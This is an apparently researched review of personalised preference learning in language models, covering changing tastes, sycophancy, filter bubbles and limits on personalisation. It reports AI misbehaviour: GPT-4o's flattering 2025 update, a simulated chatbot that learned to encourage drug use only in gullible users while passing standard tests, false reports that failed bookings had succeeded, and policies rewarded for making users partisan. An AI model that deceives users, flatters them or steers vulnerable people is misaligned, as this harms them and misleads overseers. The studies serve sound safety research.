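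### Making the user variable depend on context or time

A model can handle context by changing how it weights a user's preferences from one prompt to the next. *MiCRo* (2025) learns several shared reward functions and a routing network that weights them according to the prompt and other information, such as the user's instructions or history. *Group Preference Collapse in Personalized Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to questions about images. Its method stores several learned factors for each user and weights them according to the current image and question.

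This flexibility spreads the information from a user's choices across situations. If ten choices carry 2.8 bits and the user behaves differently in four kinds of situation, each situation gets an average of 0.7 bits. The method can work with so little only if people's tastes vary between situations in similar ways, so that the model can learn the pattern from other users.

The simplest way to handle changing preferences is to give older choices less weight, as *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) does when training a policy on preferences that drift. Discounting also discards information. If each choice counts 20% less than the one after it, the 19 choices of a typical PRISM participant carry only as much information as about nine equally weighted ones.

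*LATTE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off for a taste that changes at a steady rate. Suppose a system has observed the taste in ten sessions, each time with a random error of variance 1. The table uses the paper's formulas to give the expected squared error for three ways of estimating the taste in the next session.

| Change per session | Average of all ten | Latest observation | Straight line through all ten |
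|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 2.82 | 1.09 | 0.47 |

A fixed average predicts best when the taste changes by less than about 0.11 per session. Above that rate, a forecast based on the trend does better, but real tastes may not follow a straight line. The latest observation alone is a poor guide in every row because it is so noisy.

LATTE predicts how a user will write their next product review. For each past review, it subtracts the average of similar users' reviews of the same product, which leaves a vector describing how this user differed from them. A small recurrent network forecasts the next vector. On Amazon reviews, text generated from the forecast scored 25.9 out of 100 for overlap with what the user actually wrote. Text generated from the average of the past vectors scored 24.0, and text generated from only the latest vector scored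 22.2. The order of a user's reviews therefore carries some information, but the comparison with other reviewers mattered more, since removing it lowered the score for book reviews from 26.5 to 22.6. The experiment involved no choices between responses, so it doesn't show that forecasting would improve a reward model.

Other methods update continuously, but their tests of changing preferences use simulated users. In *PREFER* (2026), the estimated weights follow a gradual shift from one interest to another, with a delay. *PEARL* (2026) simulates preferences that reverse, and finds that trying new options during the change improves results once they settle. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a policy learns from a user's replies and reverses its behaviour when the user's preference reverses. A related test in the same paper introduces three compatible preferences over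 1,500 interactions, far more feedback than most people give.

A method that adapts quickly could also forget tastes that haven't changed. *WASP* (2026) tests for this with a simulated user who first reveals preferences about several film genres, then reverses some, confirms others and doesn't mention the rest. The model has to update only the reversed preferences.

Users can also say that their preferences have changed. Li, Paranjape and colleagues tested language models on simulated users whose conversations mentioned a life event, such as a new job, but not the preference it had changed. On 200 questions, with only the relevant conversations in the prompt, GPT-6 Astra chose the response that fitted the user's current preference 27% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 percentage points.

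## Does personalisation make models more sycophantic?

Sycophancy means agreeing with users, or validating what they say or do, when correction or qualification is needed. Some people prefer answers that agree with them, and they show this when they choose between responses. A user variable can represent this preference just as it can represent a preference for short answers. A policy trained on the personalised reward will then give those users the agreement they like.

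Suppose a user states a false belief, and the policy can either correct or endorse it. The correction scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for agreement, and the endorsement scores the reverse. Nine in ten users weight accuracy at 2 and agreement at 1, so for them the correction leads by 1. The tenth weights accuracy at 1 and agreement at 3, so the correction trails by 2. In the pooled data, the correction wins with probability 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.67, which corresponds to a lead of 0.71. The table shows how often a policy that started with even odds would correct the belief after training at β = 5.

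| Users | Pooled reward | Personal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten, who favour accuracy | 97.2% | 99.3% |
| One in ten, who favour agreement | 97.2% | 0.005% |
| Average | 97.2% | 89.4% |

Personalisation raises the share of endorsements from 2.8% to 10.6%, and almost all of them go to the users who reward them. Other users get slightly more corrections than before.

Pooling protects the tenth user only because most people prefer the opposite. If nine in ten preferred the endorsement by 1 and one in ten preferred the correction by 2, the pooled policy would endorse the belief 97% of the time for everyone, and personalisation would help the minority who want the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported that reward models sometimes score sycophantic responses above more truthful ones, and suggested combining the preferences of more people. This works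 only if most people recognise and prefer the truthful response.

### Do people's choices reward agreement?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to measure sycophancy without treating all agreement as a fault. Their grader, a language model, first labels each claim a user makes as, for example, valid, refuted, contested among experts, or a personal experience that nobody can check. It then rates the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). A response counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that warrants correction. The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test items, and a panel of experts on 93% of 99 others.

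Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied this scale to people's choices in three datasets. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the chosen response was more agreeable than the alternative, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
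| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The preference for agreement is weak, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. In HH-RLHF, the gap in favour of agreement is 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. Chatbot Arena is an exception, with gaps of 14.2 and 23.4. In Community Alignment the gaps are 4.1 and −2.3, so annotators slightly preferred responses that challenged invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Three of the paper's nine authors also helped to create Community Alignment, but two other graders also gave it the smallest gap.

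For personalised training, differences between people matter more than the average. An average gap of 1.5 points could come from two groups with opposite tastes, and only then would a user variable have much to capture. The preference for validating responses was stronger in conversations where the user seemed closed to disagreement, which is some sign of variation, but it could reflect the conversation as much as the person.

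Training can magnify a weak preference for agreement. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response wins 59% of comparisons, excluding ties, which is a log-odds lead of 0.35. If two responses differed only in agreeableness, a policy that started with even odds would write the agreeable one 85% of the time after training that multiplies this lead by β = 5. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally analyses this amplification, including for best-of-N, where a larger N selects responses with more extreme rewards.

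*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) suggests that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy. It tested open models after each stage of training. Models trained only to predict text often gave up correct answers under pressure. Preference training lowered the rate at which this happened in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, and raised it by 3.3 percentage points in OLMo 3. On a separate test of agreement with the user's opinions, OLMo 3's score rose by 8.0 points during training on example answers, another 2.2 during preference training, and another 11.7 during the final stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

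AI judges can also introduce a bias towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 desirable qualities that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness, and had Claude Opus write a scoring rubric for each. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a judge that applied one of these rubrics or a rubric favouring the opposite quality.

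After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% with the rubrics and 36.93% with their opposites, a gap of 2.95 points, up from 1.66 at step 500. With a neutral judge it averaged 37.89%, so the rubrics raised the rate by only about two points, even though the researchers had picked the qualities they emphasised to produce an effect. Among rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values, some raised the rate and others lowered it. This matters for P-GenRM, the reward model that writes its own criteria for each user. If a user's history suggests that they like support, such a model could write criteria that penalise correction.

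### When users' reactions become the reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

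The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, the users who tried the update seemed to like it, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

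The ratings changed one model for everybody, so this was a failure of pooled feedback. OpenAI also reported that a user's stored memories sometimes made the problem worse, but had no evidence that they did so broadly. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI pointed out that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. This is an argument for personalisation, but if developers learned each user's tastes from the same kind of ratings, they could reproduce the problem in each user's personalised model.

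An earlier simulation showed how feedback can teach a model to treat users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as the temptation to use drugs, and the prompt described each user's character.

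In one version, only 2% of the users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and their descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on it. The model learned to encourage these users while giving appropriate advice to the rest. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something in the text distinguished the two groups. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training, because those tests contained nothing to trigger the behaviour.

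The model had no user variable and identified the vulnerable users from the prompt alone. Williams and colleagues expected that training separate weights for each user would make the effect worse, but did not test this. They also designed the ratings and the clues themselves, so the experiment shows that training can single out a small group, but not how many real people would reward such responses.

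### Profiles and memories in the prompt

Most of the evidence that personalisation increases sycophancy concerns profiles and memories placed in the prompt, not trained user variables. In the largest test, Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit inappropriate agreement and tailored to one of 953 fictional users. They sent these messages to 14 models, preceded by different kinds of text.

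| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| That user's profile, in one paragraph | +6.97 points |
| Somebody else's profile | Little change |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 points |
| A long conversation with personal content, but no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| The user's profile, then the maths, science and coding conversation | +2.42 points |
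| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 points |

Giving the model another user's profile is the prompt equivalent of the other-user control, and it shows that the effect depends on the profile matching the message. The user's own profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, from 0.3 percentage points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. But how users phrased their messages mattered more than the profile. With no added text, inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% when the message signalled that the user didn't want disagreement and 14.0% when it invited criticism.

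Fictional users express their preferences more clearly than real people do, and each message was related to something in the user's profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore think their figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary use.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations and found larger effects in some models. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot for their everyday questions, asking an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

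| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with a memory profile | Change with the student's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | Not significant | +25 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

A memory profile is a language model's summary of the student, based on the conversations. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the response, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Consistent with this, responses were no more sycophantic when a model understood the student's personality better. Conversations unrelated to the student also raised sycophancy, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead found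 a slight fall after a long technical conversation, but the two studies used different models and text.

Reflecting a person's political views, by contrast, seems to require information about that person. Jain and colleagues had the students rate how closely explanations of policy matched their own views. Adding the conversations raised these ratings only when the model accurately inferred the student's politics.

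Kelley and Riedl (2026) distinguish emotional support from independence of judgement in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They gave nine models the same prompts with and without a randomly generated user profile, and an AI judge compared the two responses. The table gives the average share of comparisons in which the personalised response showed more of each quality, so 50% means the profile made no difference.

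| Situation | Quality | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Emotional validation | 65.8% |
| Personal advice | Acceptance of the user's framing of the problem | 26.8% |
| Moral judgement | Emotional validation | 63.8% |
| Moral judgement | Acceptance of the user's framing | 50.9% |
| Debate | Openness to the user's opinion | 70.4% |

When giving advice, the models used the user's profile to diagnose the problem differently, which made them both more supportive and more challenging. In debates, they conceded more. In ten-round debates with one of the models, however, a profile alone did not make it abandon its position more often. It did so more often when its opponent argued from personal experience, but this changed the arguments as well as the amount of personal information, so more persuasive arguments may explain the difference.

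Kelley and Riedl assigned profiles at random, so their profiles resembled the mismatched ones that had little effect in the test of 14 models. The results may differ because the studies used different measures. A side-by-side comparison can detect a slight change in tone, whereas the rate of inappropriate agreement changes only when a response stops challenging a claim it should challenge.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) tested memory systems, which store facts about users and retrieve those that seem relevant to a new question. The test questions included false statements and exaggerated value claims related to each user's profile, and a higher score out of 100 means the model resisted these more. On false statements, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 without memory and between 37.8 and 44.4 with it, depending on the memory system. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 88.6 to between 55.8 and 62.0. The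 benchmark's headline drop of 26–61% also covers irrelevant personal references and repetitive answers, so it isn't a measure of sycophancy.

These losses seem to conflict with Kelley and Riedl's finding that profiles did not systematically increase sycophancy on multiple-choice knowledge questions. The results probably differ because a random personality has no bearing on such questions, while Hu and colleagues wrote false statements to fit the user's interests. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) also paired factual questions with related user histories, and found that models sometimes gave answers that fitted the history instead of the facts. In a simulation, small language models played users who learned from larger models. The simulated users' final answers were 10.5% less accurate on average when the larger model had the user's history.

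All these studies found that personal information made at least some models more agreeable or validating, but their results differ on how much and on whether unrelated text has the same effect. The very small changes in Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.1 suggest that a model can use a profile without becoming much more sycophantic, at least on these tests.

### Policies trained with user variables

There seems to be no published test of whether a fitted user variable makes a policy more sycophantic than pooled training does. The nearest evidence is in *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), which describes fine-tuning a separate reward model for each user. The starting model already favoured safe responses and sound reasoning. On two datasets, fine-tuning improved predictions of users' choices but substantially lowered scores for safety and reasoning on RewardBench, a standard test of reward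 models. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, where there was little to personalise, both stayed about the same. RewardBench doesn't measure sycophancy, but the result shows that fitting a reward model to one person can weaken qualities that the pooled model had.

Findings about profiles in prompts may not apply to user variables. A model interprets a profile using what it has learned about how people talk to each other, so a profile can increase agreement even if the user has never rewarded agreement. A user variable captures a taste for agreement only if that taste helps to predict the user's choices. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that removing the personal part of the reward hardly changed accuracy, so that part can't have captured much of a taste for agreement. A product that collected each user's ratings for months could capture far more.

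A direct test would train a pooled policy and a personalised one on the same choices, then compare their answers to questions that contain false claims. The personalised policy would answer each question using the user's own latent variable, the average user's and a stranger's. If the mechanism in the opening example is real, this policy should agree with false claims more often when given the variable of someone who rewarded agreement, and less often when given that of someone who rewarded correction.

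### Personalising manner but not facts

Kelley and Riedl suggest that personalisation should change how a model communicates but not what it presents as true. Their results on personal advice show that this is possible, since the models offered more emotional support while questioning the user's framing more often. But they warn that users may mistake warmth and hedging for agreement.

With a factorised reward, a developer could give accuracy the same weight for everyone. In the opening example, fixing that weight at 2 would still leave the endorsement ahead by 1 for the user who gives agreement a weight of 3, so the developer would also have to limit the weight on agreement. A limit of 1.5 would put the correction ahead by 0.5, and the policy would choose it 92% of the time at β = 5. The method also needs a separate measure of accuracy, because the base functions that training finds have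 no fixed meaning.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) similarly splits the training reward according to two conditions. A model's answers should stay the same when a user merely asserts authority, and should change when the evidence changes. The second condition matters because a model could satisfy the first by never changing its answers. A developer could apply the same idea to user variables by letting them change the tone of a factual answer but not its claims.

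Another proposal, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), scores answers during training with Bayesian truth serum. Under this scoring rule, each answer comes with a prediction of what others will answer, and answers that turn out to be more common than predicted earn a higher reward. The paper proves that, under its assumptions and with a large group of responses, a truthful response has a higher expected reward than one that repeats the user's view. This doesn't guarantee that training will arrive at a truthful policy.

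A system can also switch personalisation off when it is likely to distort a factual answer. Sun and colleagues trained a small classifier on a model's internal activations to estimate how likely the user's history is to cause this. If the estimate is high, their method subtracts the change that the history made to those activations. Variants of this method raised a combined score for factual and personal questions by more than 50% on average, across three models and four ways of adding user history to the prompt. Each benchmark question either required the user's history or should have had the same answer for everyone. Deciding when to switch personalisation off would be harder for requests for advice, which often involve both facts and tastes. With a trained user variable, the equivalent step would be to replace it with the average user's variable.

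Simpler filters have performed less well. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of checking or condensing retrieved memories before the model responds. With GPT-4o-mini, the stronger ones improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20.0% but lowered performance on a test of how well the model remembers the user by up to 8.5%. Methods that preserved memory improved OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%. Jain and colleagues suggest showing users which memories influenced a response and letting them control how much the system personalises, but didn't test either idea.

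Filtering the training data can have side effects. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in a simulated booking service, where the model had learned to falsely tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, it began steering them away from booking instead. Mixing in standard safety data was even less effective. In the therapy setting, it improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

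## Can personalisation narrow what people see, and what limits have been proposed?

A filter bubble forms when software selects information to suit a person's tastes and leaves out views that conflict with them. The writer Eli Pariser popularised the term in the 2010s. An echo chamber is a setting where people meet only opinions they already share. People can build one without any algorithm by choosing whom to follow. *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more loosely, for chatbots that agree with their users' opinions. All five chatbots tested tended to do this, but the behaviour is closer to sycophancy.

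Worries about personalised models combine three claims: each user gets less varied answers, users' views change as a result, and society becomes more polarised. The first can be true without the other two, and each needs its own evidence.

Personalisation can reduce variety even when the system knows a user's tastes exactly. Suppose a user likes three kinds of music almost equally, and the reward model correctly scores them 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. A policy that initially recommended all three equally often would recommend them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time after training at β = 5, and 87%, 12% and 2% at β = 10. CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* reports a similar concern from the social scientist Sandra Matz, that AI makes safe recommendations within a user's preferences and nudges people towards conventional choices.

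Personalisation can make answers less varied for each person but more varied across the population. In the earlier example of users split 60 to 40 between detail and brevity, a pooled policy at β = 5 gave everyone the concise answer 17% of the time. Personal policies would give nearly every user only one kind of answer, but 40% of all answers would be concise. Pooling therefore risks reducing variety across the population. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites a finding that nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral on contested questions after prolonged use of language models.

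### How an estimate can confirm itself

Personalised training can create a feedback loop. The system estimates a user's tastes and writes responses to fit them. The user can choose only among those responses, and the system updates its estimate from the choices.

Suppose a user has no preference between explanations that support a tax and ones that oppose it. By chance, the user's first few choices favour the supportive explanations, and the reward model scores them 0.5 higher. At β = 5, a policy that was equally likely to write either kind now writes a supportive one 92% of the time. When it offers the user two responses, both support the tax 85% of the time, and only 14% of pairs contain one of each.

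A choice between two supportive responses doesn't show whether the user would prefer an opposing one. Such choices therefore don't reinforce a Bradley–Terry model's mistaken estimate, but they leave little data that could correct it. Out of 19 choices, the median number in PRISM, fewer than three would include both a supportive and an opposing response, compared with nine or ten before personalisation.

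Other kinds of feedback can reinforce the error. If this user gives a thumbs-up to 70% of explanations on either side, the supportive ones get twelve times as many thumbs-ups because the policy writes twelve times as many of them. A system that counts approvals without correcting for how many explanations of each kind were written will infer a strong preference that doesn't exist.

Learning from behaviour adds another source of error. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study of 715 US users' feeds, describes engagement as at best an indirect proxy for people's stated values. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues compared participants' stated favourite among four models with behaviour such as which model they spoke to first. The two agreed in only about 30–39% of cases, compared with 25% for random picks.

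A wrong estimate of a user's preferences can also become right if the user comes to like what they keep seeing. *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) simulated repeated rounds of recommendation and reading with 40,000 news articles. Calibration, which usually means keeping recommendations in proportion to a user's past reading, slowed the resulting polarisation but didn't solve it.

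Simulated readers change their minds in whatever way the designers assume, and real systems may be easier to escape. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which automated accounts with extremist viewing histories switched to moderate videos, and YouTube's recommendations soon became moderate too. Chatbot users can escape even more directly by asking for the other side.

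### Experiments with chatbots

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports two experiments with a 2023 version of GPT-4. In the first, 115 Americans researched a disputed policy, such as universal health care, and wrote a short essay about it. Some used a conventional search engine and others used a chatbot. Both tools drew on the same balanced set of documents.

The share of queries that supported a participant's existing view exceeded the share that went against it by 1.5 percentage points with the search engine and by 15 to 16 points with the chatbot, whether or not the chatbot cited its sources. But chatbot users' opinions changed no more than search engine users' did, and their essays were equally one-sided. Chatbot users did show a stronger tendency than search engine users to side with a new article that matched their view over one that opposed it.

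The second experiment was closer to personalisation. It added 148 people, each using a chatbot that leaned either towards or against the view they had given in a survey. In effect, the system had a user variable with two possible values. The first two rows of the table show the share of supporting material minus the share of opposing material, in percentage points.

| Measure | Chatbot supports the user's view | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot opposes it |
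|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 42.9 | 15.6 | 12.3 |
| Sentences in the essay | 51.7 | 34.8 | 15.6 |
| Shift towards existing view, six-point scale | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

A supportive chatbot clearly led people to ask more one-sided questions, but its effect on opinions was small and, compared with the neutral chatbot, just short of statistical significance. The neutral group came from the first experiment, so it was not randomly assigned alongside the other two groups. The researchers also slanted the chatbot deliberately, and a learned user variable might slant it much less.

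Participants noticed when the chatbot opposed them, but those with a supportive chatbot rated it about as biased as the neutral group rated theirs. This fits an argument in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) that people may mistake answers adapted to them for objective truth.

Chatbots can narrow what people see even without personalisation. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), an experiment on a live-events platform without user profiles, people who searched by chat looked at an average of 1.10 segments of the catalogue, compared with 1.87 for people who used filters and 1.62 for people who had both. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) also reports that chatbots expose people to a much narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search. To measure the effect of personalisation, researchers therefore have to compare a personalised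 chatbot with an unpersonalised one rather than with a search engine.

There is some evidence that information about users changes the views models present. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reviews studies in which models focused on regional perspectives when given a user's nationality, and described public figures more or less favourably depending on the user's political affiliation.

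*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation by having 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, one had a profile based on a survey, and one had no personal information. Personalisation made no significant difference to how close people felt to the chatbot or how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it. The trial didn't measure the range of views people saw.

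After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than the control group was. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a model intrusive when it seems to know them. But the version with memory had no stored memories yet, so its instructions to personalise may have caused the difference.

After five days, the control and memory groups felt less comfortable asking other people for advice, while the survey group's comfort with asking friends and experts did not fall. Using a chatbot may therefore narrow people's sources of advice, but personalisation did not make this worse, and the survey-based form may have helped.

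### What recommender systems did to people's views

There is more evidence on recommender systems, and the short-term results are mostly reassuring. Liu and colleagues built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. One algorithm offered three videos on the same side as the last one and one on the other side, while a second offered two of each.

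The slanted algorithm changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. A fourth experiment, which compared increasingly extreme videos with equally extreme ones, also found no substantial effect. Sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so these results can't rule out long-term effects or effects on a small, susceptible group.

Other findings are mixed. Liu and colleagues cite some experiments that found harmful polarisation, large experiments, including on Facebook, that found no effect, and one in which hiding opposing views seemed to prevent a backlash. Studies of what algorithms recommend also disagree. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) reviews earlier work in which film recommendations became slightly narrower but Google News showed no strong evidence of a filter bubble.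 *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) includes one study that found a filter bubble on YouTube, especially for right-leaning users, and another that found YouTube's algorithm favoured mainstream channels.

Some of this probably applies to chatbots. If half an hour of slanted video hardly changes opinions about gun control, a few slanted answers may not either, and the small shifts in Sharma and colleagues' second experiment are consistent with that. Tailoring also seems to add little to a chatbot's persuasiveness. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2025 study of political persuasion in which personalised arguments, including some produced with personalised reward models, had a small effect compared with using a larger model or a different rhetorical strategy. They also cite a 2024 study, however, in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly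 more persuasive.

Conversation with a chatbot could still have effects that a feed doesn't. Even the slanted algorithm offered an opposing video at every step, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer and selects what to leave out. People also ask chatbots about many subjects besides politics, including some on which they have no firm opinion.

None of these experiments can establish the third claim, about society. They change the information that separate individuals receive, so they can't show what happens to shared knowledge when everyone relies on a different version of the same assistant.

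### When a system can change what people want

If a system can change people's preferences, satisfying those preferences is no longer a well-defined goal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best policy depends on whether the user's earlier, current or later preferences count.

Suppose an assistant answers two political questions and can make each answer balanced, slanted or extreme. At first the user rates these 1, 0 and −4. Reading a slanted or extreme answer makes the user partisan, and from then on the ratings are −1, 2 and 4. The table gives the total rating of three possible pairs of answers.

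| The two answers | By the user's first preferences | By preferences at the time of each answer | By the user's final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, balanced | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Slanted, extreme | −4 | 4 | 6 |
| Extreme, extreme | −8 | 0 | 8 |

Each way of counting favours a different pair, and none of the other six pairs scores higher in any column. In the last two columns, the assistant is rewarded for making the user partisan. With current preferences, it starts with a slanted answer because the user doesn't mind it much, then benefits once the user has become partisan.

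Carroll and colleagues argue that this choice is implicit in common training methods. Recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time count current preferences. Standard RLHF is closest to counting final preferences, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Learning a reward model once and then training on it can amount to counting first preferences.

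Judging a system only by a user's initial preferences removes the direct reward for changing the user, but it can stop people from changing their own minds. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose reward model is personalised to a man who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Refitting the reward model later may not help, because he may still express the same preferences.

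Planning further ahead can increase the reward a system gets from some kinds of influence on users. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of systems where one action changes the user permanently, influence becomes optimal over a long enough period if the new preferences allow a higher average reward. The methods for user variables described so far mostly score one response at a time, so they give little incentive for such plans. Training on immediate reward isn't a complete protection, though, because clickbait is rewarded at once and loses the user's trust only later.

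We can't tell from the ratings alone which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues give two examples with identical numbers. In one, a system turns a man into a conspiracy theorist, and in the other, it nudges a tired woman to exercise. Both are glad of it afterwards. Most people would judge the two cases differently, which requires a value judgement that the formula doesn't contain.

Their most cautious proposal allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every set of preferences the user could have. In the table, if doing nothing means giving balanced answers, only the first row passes, because every other pair scores lower under the user's initial preferences. The rule can also forbid useful influence, such as the nudge to exercise. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in total and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is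 too cautious to be practical.

### Limits on what a user variable can change

*Personalisation within bounds* (2023), a policy paper led by Hannah Rose Kirk, proposes limits at three levels. Governments and international bodies would set rules that nobody can switch off, organisations would add their own, and users could personalise within what remains. The paper does not test this framework, and it acknowledges that enforcement would be difficult.

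Checking compliance would be one of the main difficulties. A regulator can put a fixed list of questions to a single public model, but a model with a user variable behaves differently for each user. With only six weights, testing every combination of ten values for each would require a million versions. A small sample could miss a harmful response that only a few users receive, as standard tests did in the earlier therapy chatbot simulation.

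A second proposal is to require variety directly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* recommends "bounded personalization with explicit diversity constraints". In the tax example, the system could reserve one comparison in five for a pair with one response from each side. The share of pairs that offer both sides would rise from 14% to 31%, so 19 choices would include about six chances to correct the estimate instead of fewer than three. However, each reserved comparison would include a response that the user is predicted to like less. Seeing more varied content also may not change people's views. Liu and colleagues cite a study of more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users in which nudges increased consumption of balanced news but had no detectable effect on attitudes.

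A developer could also cap the personal part of the reward so that the user variable can't override the shared part. Existing methods usually apply only soft limits. The personalised model in PRISM-X, for example, trains partly on a generic vector that represents all users, but this doesn't restrict how far a personal vector can depart from it.

The right cap on personal corrections depends on what it is meant to prevent. In the example with detailed and concise answers, the pooled lead for detail is 0.32, and users who prefer brevity need a personal correction of −2.52 to reach their true lead of −2.20. With corrections capped at 1, their lead would be −0.68, and at β = 5 they would still get the concise answer 97% of the time. With a cap of 0.3, they would get the detailed answer slightly more than half the time, which defeats the purpose of personalisation. A developer might want a loose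 cap for length and a tight one for political slant, but training doesn't label the base functions it finds in this way.

### Falling back on the population reward

When the posterior for a user is wide, the system could use only the population reward. This would protect new users from confident guesses based on a few careless choices. The closest test is the Community Alignment experiment described earlier, in which a personal term never improved on the population reward for new users.

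Limiting personalisation may make users only slightly worse off on average. In PRISM-X, people rated conversations with the personalised model only 1.46 points out of 100 higher than those with the model trained on pooled preferences. When shown a first response from each of four models, they picked the personalised model's 31.8% of the time and the pooled model's 28.5%. Some users could lose more than the average, however, and these would be the people whose tastes differ most from the majority's.

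The fallback also depends on the posterior being wider for users who are harder to predict. The methods described earlier don't guarantee this, so a developer would have to check it first.

### Control and privacy

Users would have trouble interpreting their own variable because its individual numbers have no fixed meaning. A system could instead show two answers to the same question, one generated with the user's variable and one with the average user's. This would double the computation for each such question, but it could reveal a slant that people would otherwise miss. Participants in Sharma and colleagues' study missed such a slant when the chatbot supported their views.

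People do use a readable record of their preferences when they have one. Kirk and colleagues showed PRISM-X participants the descriptions of good AI behaviour they had written two years earlier and let them make changes. Although 92% agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences, 46.8% edited them. Participants also preferred to provide information deliberately. On average, they rated the acceptability of methods based on explicit judgements or stated preferences at 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer tastes from sources such as chat history or psychological traits.

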